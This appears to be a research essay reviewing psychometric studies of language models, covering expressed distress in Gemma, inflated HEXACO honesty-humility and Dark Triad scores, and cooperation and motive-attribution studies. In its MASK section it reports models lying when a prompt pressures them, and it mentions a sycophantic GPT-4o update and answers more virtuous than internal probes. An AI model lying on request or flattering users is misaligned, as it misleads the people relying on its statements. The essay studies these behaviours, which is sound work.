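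To find out where the difference came from, the researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the open model OLMo. They took 20 distressed replies from Gemma, cut them off partway, reworded them and had each model continue them 50 times. The three base models behaved similarly. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the researchers cut the replies early, before any emotional language, the post-trained Gemma expressed strong distress in 6 per cent of continuations, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

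This is good evidence that post-training explains differences between companies' models. It also makes Barua's conjecture about a side effect more plausible, since Google presumably didn't intend its assistant to express despair when doing arithmetic. But post-training made two of the three model families calmer. Its effect on questionnaire scores is just as inconsistent, since neuroticism fell after tuning in one comparison described earlier but rose in most of the TRAIT pairs. We therefore can't predict whether a model will be more or less anxious just from knowing that a company post-trained it.

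The effect of training depends on its content. Soligo and colleagues gave Gemma further preference training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles, and the share of highly distressed replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent across all their tests, including ones with no numbers. Further instruction tuning on 650 calm replies did not reduce distress. In Tulu2, however, instruction tuning produced nearly all the change in personality scores, so neither stage is always the more important one.

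Context had a large effect too. The online post accompanying the paper, also titled *Gemma Needs Help*, reports that distress fell almost to zero when the user replied "Ok" instead of rejecting the answer. Hiding the model's own earlier replies also reduced it. When the researchers started the calmer, retrained Gemma partway through an extreme breakdown, its continuations scored 5 or higher 38 per cent of the time, about as often as the base model's. This fits the character account well, because the retraining had made a despairing speaker much less likely to appear but hadn't removed the model's ability to continue as one.

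A model's questionnaire scores, including its Beck score, don't reliably predict how much distress it will show in conversation under pressure. Gemma 3 scored high on both kinds of test, although Fedorinina's team used a much smaller version of it than Soligo and colleagues did. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models had elevated anxiety, depression and neuroticism scores on the Russian questionnaires, but they were among the least distressed when Soligo and colleagues had another model try to provoke negative emotions.

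Developers have begun to report similar behaviour in their safety and welfare assessments. According to Soligo and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes signs of internal and expressed distress when the model's reasoning was in conflict, and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro says the model used a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated. Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, cite bursts of frustration reported in Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable 5 models. These are isolated episodes, so they don't show that the models are more anxious than people in general. Dhoot and Shah also tried several ways of provoking Gemma 4 into the breakdowns seen in Gemma 3, and none worked.

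## Honesty-humility scores

GPT-4's raised anxiety score may come partly from ratings near the middle of the scale, but such ratings can't explain the honesty-humility averages of 4.30 or more that Barua and colleagues found, so honesty-humility is a better case for comparing the four accounts. The trait's name is misleading, because much of it concerns money and status, which are no use to a computer program, and very little concerns lying.

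### The four facets

Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* divides honesty-humility into four narrower traits, called facets. People high in sincerity don't manipulate others, and people high in fairness don't cheat or steal. People high in greed avoidance aren't interested in wealth, luxury or signs of status. People high in modesty see themselves as ordinary and claim no special treatment.

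*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reprints the HEXACO-100's four statements for each facet. The table paraphrases one statement per facet and adds the Canadian students' medians from Lee and Ashton's results sheet.

| Facet | Example statement | Agreeing with it | Student median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | I'd laugh at a person's bad jokes to get something from them | lowers the score | 3.25 |
| Fairness | I'd steal a million dollars if nobody could ever catch me | lowers the score | 3.38 |
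| Greed avoidance | Owning luxury goods would give me great pleasure | lowers the score | 2.63 |
| Modesty | I'm an ordinary person and no better than anyone else | raises the score | 3.63 |

All four greed-avoidance statements are about money or expensive possessions, including a car and a home in a high-class neighbourhood. The four fairness statements are about stealing, taking a bribe, using counterfeit notes and buying stolen property. Half of the sixteen statements therefore describe temptations that software doesn't have. A model that describes itself as software can truthfully deny wanting an expensive car, and the scorer will count the denial as humility.

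If a model gave the highest-scoring answer to every greed-avoidance statement and otherwise answered like the median student, it would score about 3.8 overall, one standard deviation above the students' 3.22. If it also gave the highest-scoring answer to every fairness statement, it would score 4.22, close to the lowest of GPT-4's averages in Barua's study, even though its answers on sincerity and modesty would still match the median student's.

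That probably isn't the whole explanation for GPT-4, which averaged 4.63 when Peereboom and colleagues gave it the shorter HEXACO-60. In the *Scoring Keys for the 60-Item Version*, three of the ten honesty-humility statements are about fairness and two are about greed avoidance. Even if GPT-4 scored 5 on all five of those, it would have averaged 4.26 on the other five, which cover sincerity and modesty. But the two modesty statements concern respect and high status, and software may have little use for these either. If GPT-4 also scored 5 on those, it would have averaged only 3.77 on sincerity, about half a point above the student median.

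Some models also score high while describing themselves as people. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of GPT-3*, tested OpenAI's Davinci-003 twice in December 2022. Before the questionnaires, they asked whether it had friends, a home and emotions, and whether it slept. It answered yes each time and said it was 25. It then scored 4.90 out of 5 on honesty-humility, although the person it described would have a use for a million dollars.

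### Scores against human norms

The next table shows how far the models' scores were from each study's human norm, in standard deviations of that norm. Peereboom and colleagues used their own British sample as the norm. Bodroža and colleagues, who tested seven models in a later version of their paper, used Lee and Ashton's online sample.

| Study | Model | Score | Human norm (SD) | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
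| Peereboom and colleagues, HEXACO-60 | GPT-3.5 | 3.60 | 3.58 (0.65) | 0.0 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.46 | | +1.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 4.63 | | +1.6 |
| Bodroža and colleagues, HEXACO-100 | GPT-4 | 3.85 | 3.30 (0.74) | +0.7 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 3.91 | | +0.8 |
| | Gemini | 4.16 | | +1.2 |
| | Mixtral | 4.47 | | +1.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 4.54 | | +1.7 |
| | Llama 3 | 4.57 | | +1.7 |
| | "GPT-3" | 4.91 | | +2.2 |

None of these 2022–2024 models scored below the human norm, and most scored more than one standard deviation above it. The two results for GPT-4 differ by 0.78 points. Peereboom's deserves much more weight because it averages 387 questionnaires, while Bodroža's averages two. Bodroža's reported mean and standard deviation imply that GPT-4 scored about 3.4 in one session and 4.3 in the other, so a single session could have made its score look either ordinary or remarkably high.

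GPT-3.5's average of 3.60 is harder to trust as evidence that a post-trained model can match people because its other answers in the same study were odd. On four scales of dark traits, rated from 1 to 6, its averages were all about 1.7, with standard deviations of about 1.66. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for such an average. It would result if about one run in seven gave nearly every dark statement the top rating and the other runs gave the bottom one. The positive correlation between honesty-humility and cruelty in GPT-3.5 may therefore come from a minority of runs in which the model applied the scale incorrectly, which weakens the correlation as evidence about the structure of its personality.

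Mistral's Mixtral model averaged 1.6 standard deviations above the human norm on honesty-humility and 1.3 above it on Machiavellianism. This is a strange combination, because in people honesty-humility is close to the opposite of the dark traits, which include Machiavellianism. With only two sessions it could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the high honesty-humility score as proof of a scrupulous character.

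The choice of human norm affects the size of the deviations and, for GPT-3, their direction. Miotto and colleagues compared GPT-3's average of 3.75 with four groups. It was 1.0 standard deviation above male college students, 0.7 above female college students, level with men in a community sample, and 0.5 below women in that sample. The GPT-4 average that Peereboom's team found would be above all four groups, by 1.3 to 2.2 standard deviations.

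### The missing base-model score

The highest score in the table belongs to text-davinci-003, a post-trained model. It is labelled GPT-3, which sounds like a base model, and such a high score from a base model would seriously undermine the post-training account. But the first version of the paper calls the model Davinci-003, and its HEXACO scores there match those of "GPT-3" in the later version to within 0.01. Bodroža's team expected a socially desirable profile from the model because it was post-trained.

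They also report that the model's agreement with itself between the two sessions was zero on honesty-humility, and therefore treat the score as unreliable. The reported figures suggest that its answers were in fact consistent. In the first session, the model gave the humblest possible answer, scored 5, to all sixteen statements. In the second it averaged about 4.81, which is only three points short of the maximum total of 80, so at least thirteen answers must have been the same. The coefficient measures whether statements that scored higher than others in one session did so again in the other. When every answer in a session scores 5, there are no such differences to compare, so the coefficient is zero however similar the sessions are.

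Miotto's GPT-3, which the paper calls just "DaVinci", is the only model here that might be a base model. Even if it was one, most of the gap between its score of 3.75 and text-davinci-003's 4.91 could come from how the researchers presented the questions rather than from post-training. Miotto's team put each statement in a separate prompt, whereas Bodroža's team split all their questionnaires between two long prompts. Showing GPT-4 twenty Big Five questions at once instead of one moved its scores by 1.2 human standard deviations on average, and the gap between the two GPT-3 results is about 1.6.

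*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gives the 100-item HEXACO to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. It uses the HEXACO rather than the Big Five mainly because honesty-humility bears on deception. The study tests whether personas assigned in the prompt reproduce the structure of human personality, which is a different question from how a model scores by default. It also can't show what the models were like before post-training, because all three are instruction-tuned.

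### Job applicants and deliberate faking

If models answer as people do when they want to impress, their scores should resemble those of job applicants. *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model* (Anglim, Morse and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,613 Australian applicants with the same number of people who took the HEXACO for research, matched for age and sex. The applicants averaged 4.01 on honesty-humility and the non-applicants 3.66, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations.

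Some members of both groups took a similar questionnaire an average of 1.6 years later, with nothing at stake. The gap between them on honesty-humility shrank from 0.68 standard deviations to 0.07, so the applicants weren't simply more honest people.

*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a meta-analysis, reaches a similar conclusion for personality tests in general. It combines 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their scores were moderately more desirable when they were applying, and varied slightly less. For honesty-humility, Anglim and colleagues cite an experiment in which 185 students answered the HEXACO-100 once normally and once as if trying to get a job they wanted, in either order. When the students answered as if applying, their scores were about half a standard deviation higher on honesty-humility and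 about one standard deviation higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

GPT-4's deviation in Peereboom's study was 1.05 points, three times the applicants' rise of 0.35. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, about one in twenty would reach 4.63. The usual exaggeration of applicants trying to make a good impression could therefore explain some of GPT-4's score, but probably not all of it. However, a model might exaggerate more than an applicant, who has to worry that an interviewer will find the answers implausible.

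The pattern across traits is rougher evidence. Applicants scored higher on four traits by similar amounts: 0.86 standard deviations for honesty-humility, 0.73 for extraversion, 1.06 for agreeableness and 0.77 for conscientiousness. GPT-4's deviations on these traits were 1.6, 1.7, 1.3 and 1.5. This looks like the applicants' pattern at about twice the size, with GPT-4 at least as unusual in extraversion as in honesty. Openness doesn't fit, because applicants scored only 0.09 higher on it and GPT-4 scored 1.0 higher. Still, a single explanation for the higher scores on several desirable traits seems more promising than one for honesty alone.

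Bodroža and colleagues argue that the models' virtuous scores are probably not due to a response bias. They also gave the models a questionnaire on impression management, the habit of presenting oneself too favourably, and most models scored in the average range on its scale for warmth and dutifulness. Llama 3's results weaken this argument, because it had the second-highest honesty-humility score and was 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on that scale. For text-davinci-003, the first version of the paper reports a score of 5.80, 2.2 standard deviations above the norm, while the later version reports 4.00 for "GPT-3". Anglim's team also point out that, in people, such scales partly measure real differences in personality, so a high score doesn't prove that someone is pretending.

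### Whether models behave as honestly as they score

In people, high honesty-humility is often associated with ethical decisions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, March 2025) introduced MASK, the nearest large test of honesty in models. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is intended to make someone else believe it. By this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a common error is inaccurate but hasn't lied.

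Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps in a press statement. The researchers then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the position in the first reply with the belief. On a sample of 150 cases, this procedure agreed with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time.

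None of the models whose results Ren and colleagues show was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. The other cases included lies, but also many in which the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 per cent of cases, and Grok 2 most, in 63.0 per cent. GPT-4o, which had scored 1.7 standard deviations above the human norm on honesty-humility, lied in 44.5 per cent. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

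*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an honesty score of 68.99 per cent, and 74.24 per cent with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The report averages only over cases it counts as well defined, whereas the 46 per cent is a share of all cases, including evasions, so the higher scores don't show an improvement. The report does confirm that accuracy can rise without a similar rise in honesty. Llama 3.1 was more accurate with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion (72.88 against 64.38 per cent), but the two versions had nearly the same honesty score.

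Honesty-humility and truthful assertion are different things, so GPT-4o's falsehoods in MASK don't show that the questionnaire is wrong and the model is really dishonest. Someone low in honesty-humility deceives or exploits others for personal gain. In MASK, the falsehood usually serves whoever wrote the prompt, and the model gains nothing. Similarly, an employee who lives modestly and would never take a bribe might still write a misleading press release when told to.

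MASK also lacks a human norm, so its results can't show whether GPT-4o lies more or less than people would under the same pressure. They do show that a score of 4.54 doesn't guarantee that a model will tell the truth when someone has asked it not to.

Sincerity should be the facet most closely related to behaviour in conversation, because its statements are about flattery and pretended liking. But OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o in April 2025 gives reason to doubt that even sincerity scores reflect how a model treats its users. A model's questionnaire answers can reject flattery while its replies to users are flattering, and nobody has directly compared the two kinds of response.

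In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested models' decisions instead of asking models to describe themselves. They wrote scenarios for police officers, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait, and asked models playing invented officers to choose one. The trait scores correlated better with other tests of behaviour than scores from a HEXACO-style questionnaire did. One of those tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. By Ren's definitions that is mostly accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about lying. The scores are also hard to compare with a human norm, because a model that picks the conscientious response in a scenario can't also pick the honest one.

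### What each account explains

The text account explains greed avoidance least well. Human writing includes a lot of advertising, so it would be surprising if a model became unusually indifferent to luxury by learning to imitate it. Fairness is easier to explain, because people who write about theft and bribery usually condemn them. The text account can also explain a moderate deviation, because the size of the deviation depends on which human norm is used. If training text conveyed the personality of Miotto's community sample, a model would score between 3.76 and 3.98, which is 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations above the norm that Bodroža's team used but still well below GPT-4's 4.63.

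Sincerity is the honesty-humility trait easiest to attribute to post-training, because developers say they want honest assistants. They have no comparable reason to discourage a taste for expensive neighbourhoods, so post-training would have to raise greed avoidance as a side effect. This explanation also has to account for why text-davinci-003 scored 4.91 while GPT-3.5, a later model from the same company, scored 3.60 in one study and 3.91 in another. Knowing that a model has had post-training is not enough to predict its score.

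The character account can explain the scores on all four facets together. A helpful AI in a story doesn't covet sports cars, take bribes or demand respect, and a conscientious human adviser probably doesn't either, which would explain why text-davinci-003 scored so high while describing itself as a person. However, it described itself as a woman in the first session and a man in the second, while its honesty-humility score barely changed. If post-training selected a character, it seems to have fixed the character's virtues much more firmly than its identity. The account would be more convincing if someone had predicted this beforehand.

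If the measurement account is right and models are presenting themselves well, their scores should rise most on fairness, and the other facets should follow roughly the order seen in job applicants. Anglim's applicants scored 0.45 points higher than non-applicants on fairness, 0.35 higher on both greed avoidance and modesty, and 0.26 higher on sincerity. Admitting that one would steal a million dollars (a fairness item) looks much worse than admitting to having laughed at a bad joke (a sincerity item). If models are instead answering as software with no use for money, greed avoidance should rise most, because people score lowest on it and models have the most room to score higher.

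Barua, Peereboom and Bodroža's teams all report one score for the whole trait, which hides this difference. Peereboom's team have published their data, so other researchers could compare the ten statements without testing more models. The HEXACO-100 would be better for new work because it has four statements per facet. Heckman (2022), summarizing Lee and Ashton's research, gives an average facet reliability of .70 among students and .73 online, with greed avoidance the highest at .81 and .83.

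Scoring each facet at every training stage of Olmo 3 would further distinguish between the accounts. High scores on fairness and sincerity in a base model that clearly understood the statements would favour the text account. If sincerity rose after post-training while greed avoidance stayed near the human norm, the developers' stated aims would be a good explanation. If all four facets rose together, the character account would fit better, especially if telling the model that it was an ordinary person with rent to pay lowered greed avoidance again.

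## Whether models really lean towards agreeable and unthreatening profiles

Barua and colleagues thought that GPT-4's high honesty-humility, low Machiavellianism, low narcissism and raised anxiety all made it nicer and less threatening, which would suggest a single cause. But the argument fails if GPT-4 deviates in the opposite direction on other tests, or if the four deviations are one or two differences measured several times.

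### The Dark Triad scores on a common scale

Barua and colleagues compared GPT-4's Dark Triad scores with those another team had published for older models. GPT-4 had taken the Dirty Dozen, which uses ratings from 1 to 9, while the older models had taken the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements rated from 1 to 5. The comparison table puts the raw scores side by side. It also lists the Dirty Dozen's human norm for narcissism under psychopathy, and vice versa. GPT-4 therefore appears more narcissistic than people and far less psychopathic, which the correct norms don't support.

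The two scales are easier to compare if we express each score as a percentage of the way from the bottom of its scale to the top. GPT-4's Machiavellianism score of 1.65 becomes $(1.65-1)/(9-1)$, or 8 per cent, and the human norm of 3.78 becomes 35 per cent. The last two columns give the other team's later results for GPT-4 on the Short Dark Triad.

| Trait | Dirty Dozen: GPT-4, temp. 0.0 | Temp. 0.5 | Temp. 1.0 | Human norm | Short Dark Triad: GPT-4 | Human norm |
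|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 8% | 13% | 13% | 35% | 55% | 49% |
| Narcissism | 23% | 31% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 49% |
| Psychopathy | 14% | 15% | 19% | 18% | 21% | 27% |

The correction strengthens Barua's case on the Dirty Dozen. GPT-4's narcissism score at temperature 1.0 was the highest in its column of the original table, but as a percentage it is lower than every older model's. The paper's conclusion mentions low narcissism only at temperature 0.0, although the score was below the correct norm at all three temperatures.

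Scores from the two tests can't be compared directly, even as percentages. The human norm for Machiavellianism is 49 per cent on the Short Dark Triad and 35 per cent on the other test, presumably because the Short Dark Triad's statements are easier to agree with. Each score therefore has to be compared with the norm for its own test. On the Short Dark Triad, GPT-4 scored above the norm for two of the three traits.

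### GPT-4 on the Short Dark Triad

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) reported those results in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, and added GPT-4 in a later version. They put each statement in its own prompt, used all 120 possible orders of the five answer options, and sampled three answers for each order. They also gave the models a Big Five questionnaire.

| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
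|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 3.87 | 2.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 | 4.03 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 | 4.44 | 2.32 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 | 3.70 | 2.83 |
| Human norm | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 | 3.78 | 2.90 |

The abstract reports that all the models scored above the human average on the Short Dark Triad. The table has an exception, since GPT-4 was below the norm on psychopathy. Its other two deviations are modest, about 0.35 standard deviations for Machiavellianism and 0.66 for narcissism. (The paper describes its human standard deviations as the spread of ten studies' averages, but at 0.61 to 0.65 they look more like the spread between people.)

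*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), whose first author is a different Li, got different results from the same test. *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey by Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), quotes its GPT-4 scores as 2.44 for Machiavellianism, 2.78 for narcissism and 1.44 for psychopathy, all below the same human norms. The two Li papers agree about GPT-4's psychopathy but put its Machiavellianism and narcissism on opposite sides of the norm. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) still cites the higher scores as a sign of "latent dark traits", but such conflicting results can't support that conclusion.

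Results from a third questionnaire support Barua's view. *Behind the Screen* (2024) gave the Dark Factor test, which covers ten dark traits, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a hundred times per setting. Their average scores would place them in the bottom 6 and 12 per cent of people who have taken it. When GPT-4 was assigned a personality, its averages rose to between 4.17 and 4.58, near the top of the scale, so the low scores reflect the default assistant's behaviour rather than a limit on what the model can express.

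The wording of the statements probably explains some of the disagreement between tests. To agree with the Dirty Dozen's Machiavellianism statement "I tend to manipulate others to get my way" is to admit to manipulation, while the Short Dark Triad's "Whatever it takes, you must get the important people on your side" is closer to career advice. Llama-2-chat slightly agreed with the second statement, explaining that support from important people can be crucial to achieving an outcome. It also agreed that people who mess with it always regret it, and then warned that revenge can lead to further conflict. Both answers are scored as dark despite these explanations.

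How the questionnaire is presented could matter as much. Barua's team showed GPT-4 the whole questionnaire at once, whereas Li and colleagues showed it one statement at a time. Salecha's team found a shift of 1.2 standard deviations on a Big Five test, and a shift that large would take GPT-4 from slightly above the human norm for Machiavellianism to well below it.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Li's table also shows roughly how scores changed as OpenAI applied progressively more post-training to the models that followed GPT-3, a base model. Agreeableness rose from below the human norm to far above it, and psychopathy fell from above the norm to below it, as Barua's view would predict. Machiavellianism and narcissism did not fit that pattern. Both rose sharply between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, then Machiavellianism fell most of the way back while narcissism stayed high.

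However, GPT-3 is a poor starting point. A model that answers at random averages 3 on every trait. People also average almost exactly 3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only 2.09 on psychopathy, so random answers would look normal on the first two traits and high on the third. GPT-3's scores of 3.13, 3.02 and 2.93 are consistent with random answering, and so are its Big Five scores. Random answering doesn't explain all of its results, because it averaged about 2 per item on a life-satisfaction questionnaire where random answers would average 4. But its high psychopathy score is only weak evidence that pretraining produced a callous model which post-training then improved.

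The later models are easier to interpret because their scores on the three dark traits differ more from one another. InstructGPT's results are the most puzzling. This model, text-davinci-003, scored 4.91 out of 5 on honesty-humility in Bodroža's tests, but here it has the highest Machiavellianism of the five. People rarely score high on both traits, so, as with Mixtral's similar scores, at least one of the two scores may not measure in the model what it measures in people.

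Comparing generations of GPT models also can't isolate the effect of post-training. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3 as well as more heavily trained, and Li and colleagues could only assume that the GPT models shared their pretraining data. The TRAIT pairs are better evidence of post-training's effect, because they compare models before and after it, and psychopathy scores fell in every pair.

Li and colleagues also showed that training can lower all three dark traits at once. They collected 4,318 answers to the Big Five questionnaire indicating high agreeableness and low neuroticism, had GPT-3.5 write an opposite answer to each, and used the pairs for preference training on Llama-2-chat-7B. The model's Machiavellianism fell from 3.31 to 2.16, its narcissism from 3.36 to 2.52 and its psychopathy from 2.69 to 1.93, all below the human norms. The training data contained no statements from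 the Short Dark Triad. So a developer who trained directly for agreeable self-descriptions would get something like the profile Barua's team described. Meta's ordinary post-training, which aimed to make the model helpful and avoid toxic language, had left it above the norm on all three traits.

### Cooperation in games

Evidence from behaviour fits Barua's view better. In a study published in February 2024, the computer scientist Qiaozhu Mei, the economist Matthew Jackson and two colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play games that economists use to study cooperation. In one game, the player decides whether to inform on a partner in crime. In others, the player decides how to divide money. The researchers compared 30 sessions per version with the choices of more than 100,000 people from 50 countries, most of them students.

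According to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, version 4 of ChatGPT behaved much like people in most of the games. When it made choices that were less common among people, it was more cooperative and altruistic, and it often picked the option that gave the two players the highest combined total. It became even more generous when asked to explain each move, much as people do when someone is watching.

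This is some of the best evidence that models lean towards benevolence, because it doesn't depend on questionnaire statements. But it shares a weakness with the honesty-humility scores, since ChatGPT, unlike a person, loses nothing by giving money away. A model might split money evenly and deny wanting an expensive car because it has no use for either.

The same study gave ChatGPT a Big Five questionnaire, on which GPT-4 scored only as agreeable as the bottom third of people. Jackson's explanation is that the bot always does what is socially beneficial but "might not do it with as much of a smile". That may be right about ChatGPT's manner, but the explanation depends on the questionnaire score being accurate. On another Big Five questionnaire, Li's team measured GPT-4's agreeableness at one standard deviation above an American norm, higher than about five people in six.

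### How models judge a whistleblower

Much newer evidence concerns how models rate other people's motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet or reports the fraud inside the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. Respondents rate twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, three each on duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm the colleague.

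When Bauer reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated Bauer's motives more charitably than 867 people in two earlier studies did. It rated concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher and self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It also rated intent to harm lower in every version of the story. Four recent Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, showed much the same pattern. But when Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated even the good motives lower than people did, so the models seem to favour people who do the right thing rather than rate everyone favourably.

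Low ratings for hostile motives could arise in two ways. The model might represent little malice, or it might represent malice and hold it back in the answer, perhaps because post-training has discouraged such accusations. To find out which, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, which estimate a property from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that gave a different motive. The probes then read Gemma's activations at the point where it was about to give its rating. To compare the probe's output with the rating, the researchers put both on a common scale,

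$$r=\frac{x-m_0}{m_1-m_0}$$

where $x$ is the probe's output or the rating, $m_1$ is its average on texts that state the motive, and $m_0$ is its average on texts that state the opposite one.

| Motive | Reported in the clinic: internal | In the answer | Reported to authorities: internal | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
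| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the internal readings were close to zero and did not differ significantly from the answers, so Gemma's answers apparently did not conceal a less favourable internal reading of Bauer. For duty and concern for others, the answers were much higher than the internal readings. Gemma rated Bauer higher on duty than it rated people in the training texts whose sense of duty was stated outright.

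The result for overstated virtue is the firmer of the two, though both depend on the probes detecting motives that a story only implies, which they didn't always do. When the researchers added a sentence making Bauer and the colleague rivals for a job, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 on the common scale while the probe's reading rose by only 0.03, so the probe must have missed whatever changed the rating. For intent to harm, the internal reading was a little higher than the answer in both versions, as it would be if the model were suppressing something, and the estimated gaps lie at the edge of their confidence intervals. "No significant difference" is a fair description, but it doesn't rule out a small amount of suppression.

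The free-text results don't depend on the probes. In a similar story about an insurance employee called Stephan, people who explained his behaviour in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of answers. Gemma did so in at most 1 per cent. When the story included a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. Gemma can therefore explain behaviour as spite, but it rarely does so unless the story supplies a motive.

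These findings concern judgements of others, and a model can rate a whistleblower favourably without being modest or harmless itself. They are relevant to Barua's question mainly because they show that a model's answers can be more virtuous than its internal state. Nobody has applied the method to models' descriptions of themselves. Reading probes for modesty or greed just before a model responds to a HEXACO statement could show whether high honesty-humility scores are inflated in the same way.

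### Distrust, revenge and hostility

Some results contradict an agreeable, unthreatening profile. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (Yuan, Che and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's scores on 44 questionnaires with human norms. GPT-3.5 scored lower than people on trust in others and higher on narcissism and the motivation to take revenge. But it also scored higher on empathy and self-control, and lower on Machiavellianism, psychopathy and aggressive humour.

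The finding on trust is much weaker than its significance level suggests. The researchers treated ChatGPT's score as a fixed number $G$ and tested whether the human mean $M$ differed from it, using

$$t=\frac{M-G}{SD/\sqrt{N}}$$

Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{N}$ gives the difference in human standard deviations. For trust, $t$ was 4.40 with 673 people, so the difference was 0.17 standard deviations. Someone that far below average is more trusting than about 43 per cent of people. With a sample of this size, more than nine in ten individual people would also differ "significantly" from the average by the same test. Revenge motivation is a more serious exception. Its $t$ value was above 16, so the difference was at least half a standard deviation for any sample of up to a thousand people.

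ChatGPT also scored higher than people on both happiness and psychological distress, which might reflect a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The prompt began with an instruction to answer as an ordinary individual in society, so the scores may reflect how GPT-3.5 describes an ordinary person rather than how it describes itself.

In 2026, Fedorinina and colleagues found raised hostility scores in most of their 22 models, particularly for suspicion and negativism, but their prompt also told the model that it was human. The character account can readily explain both exceptions, because a model playing a person would bear grudges that a helpful assistant wouldn't. But Wu and Shi's models were also given human personas, matched to the human sample, and they were still less suspicious of Bauer than people were. Telling a model to answer as a human evidently doesn't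 restore human levels of suspicion in every task.

### Whether anxiety counts as nice

Barua and colleagues were less sure that anxiety belonged in the pattern. An anxious assistant might seem unthreatening, because it is cautious and unlikely to dominate anyone. Li and colleagues, by contrast, treat high neuroticism as a safety concern and suggest that a model with more of it may be more aggressive and harmful.

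It is better to leave anxiety out, because if high anxiety counts as unthreatening and low anxiety counts as pleasant, no anxiety score could be evidence against a nice profile. That leaves high honesty-humility, low Machiavellianism and low narcissism. These tend to go together in people, so they look more like one deviation measured with two questionnaires than three separate deviations. Agreeableness could have provided independent support, but the studies report conflicting results for GPT-4.

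### What a partial pattern suggests

The evidence better supports a narrower claim. Post-trained models mostly reject cruelty, manipulation and theft when a statement describes them plainly, and they cooperate when they lose nothing by doing so. They don't reliably reject ambition, self-regard or strategic thinking, and some describe themselves as suspicious when asked to answer as a person.

A general push towards niceness in post-training can't easily explain this pattern, because it should have lowered Machiavellianism and narcissism along with psychopathy. Nor can agreement with every statement, which should have raised all three. The character account does better, since a capable professional adviser would reject cruelty, recommend getting influential people on side and have a fairly high opinion of their own abilities. Social desirability bias predicts nearly the same answers, because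 confidence and good connections make a respondent look good and callousness doesn't. The two explanations differ on flattering statements, such as being the life of the party, that someone trying to impress would agree with but a reserved adviser would not.

Neither explanation shows where the lean comes from, but giving Wu and Shi's free-text task to a base model would be a simple way to find out. The model only has to complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". Pretraining teaches models to continue text, so a base model could do this without understanding rating scales or questionnaires. If the base version of Gemma 4 12B mentioned spite about as often as people do, post-training would be responsible for the model no longer mentioning it. If the base version hardly ever mentioned spite either, the model would already have learned the charitable reading from text.
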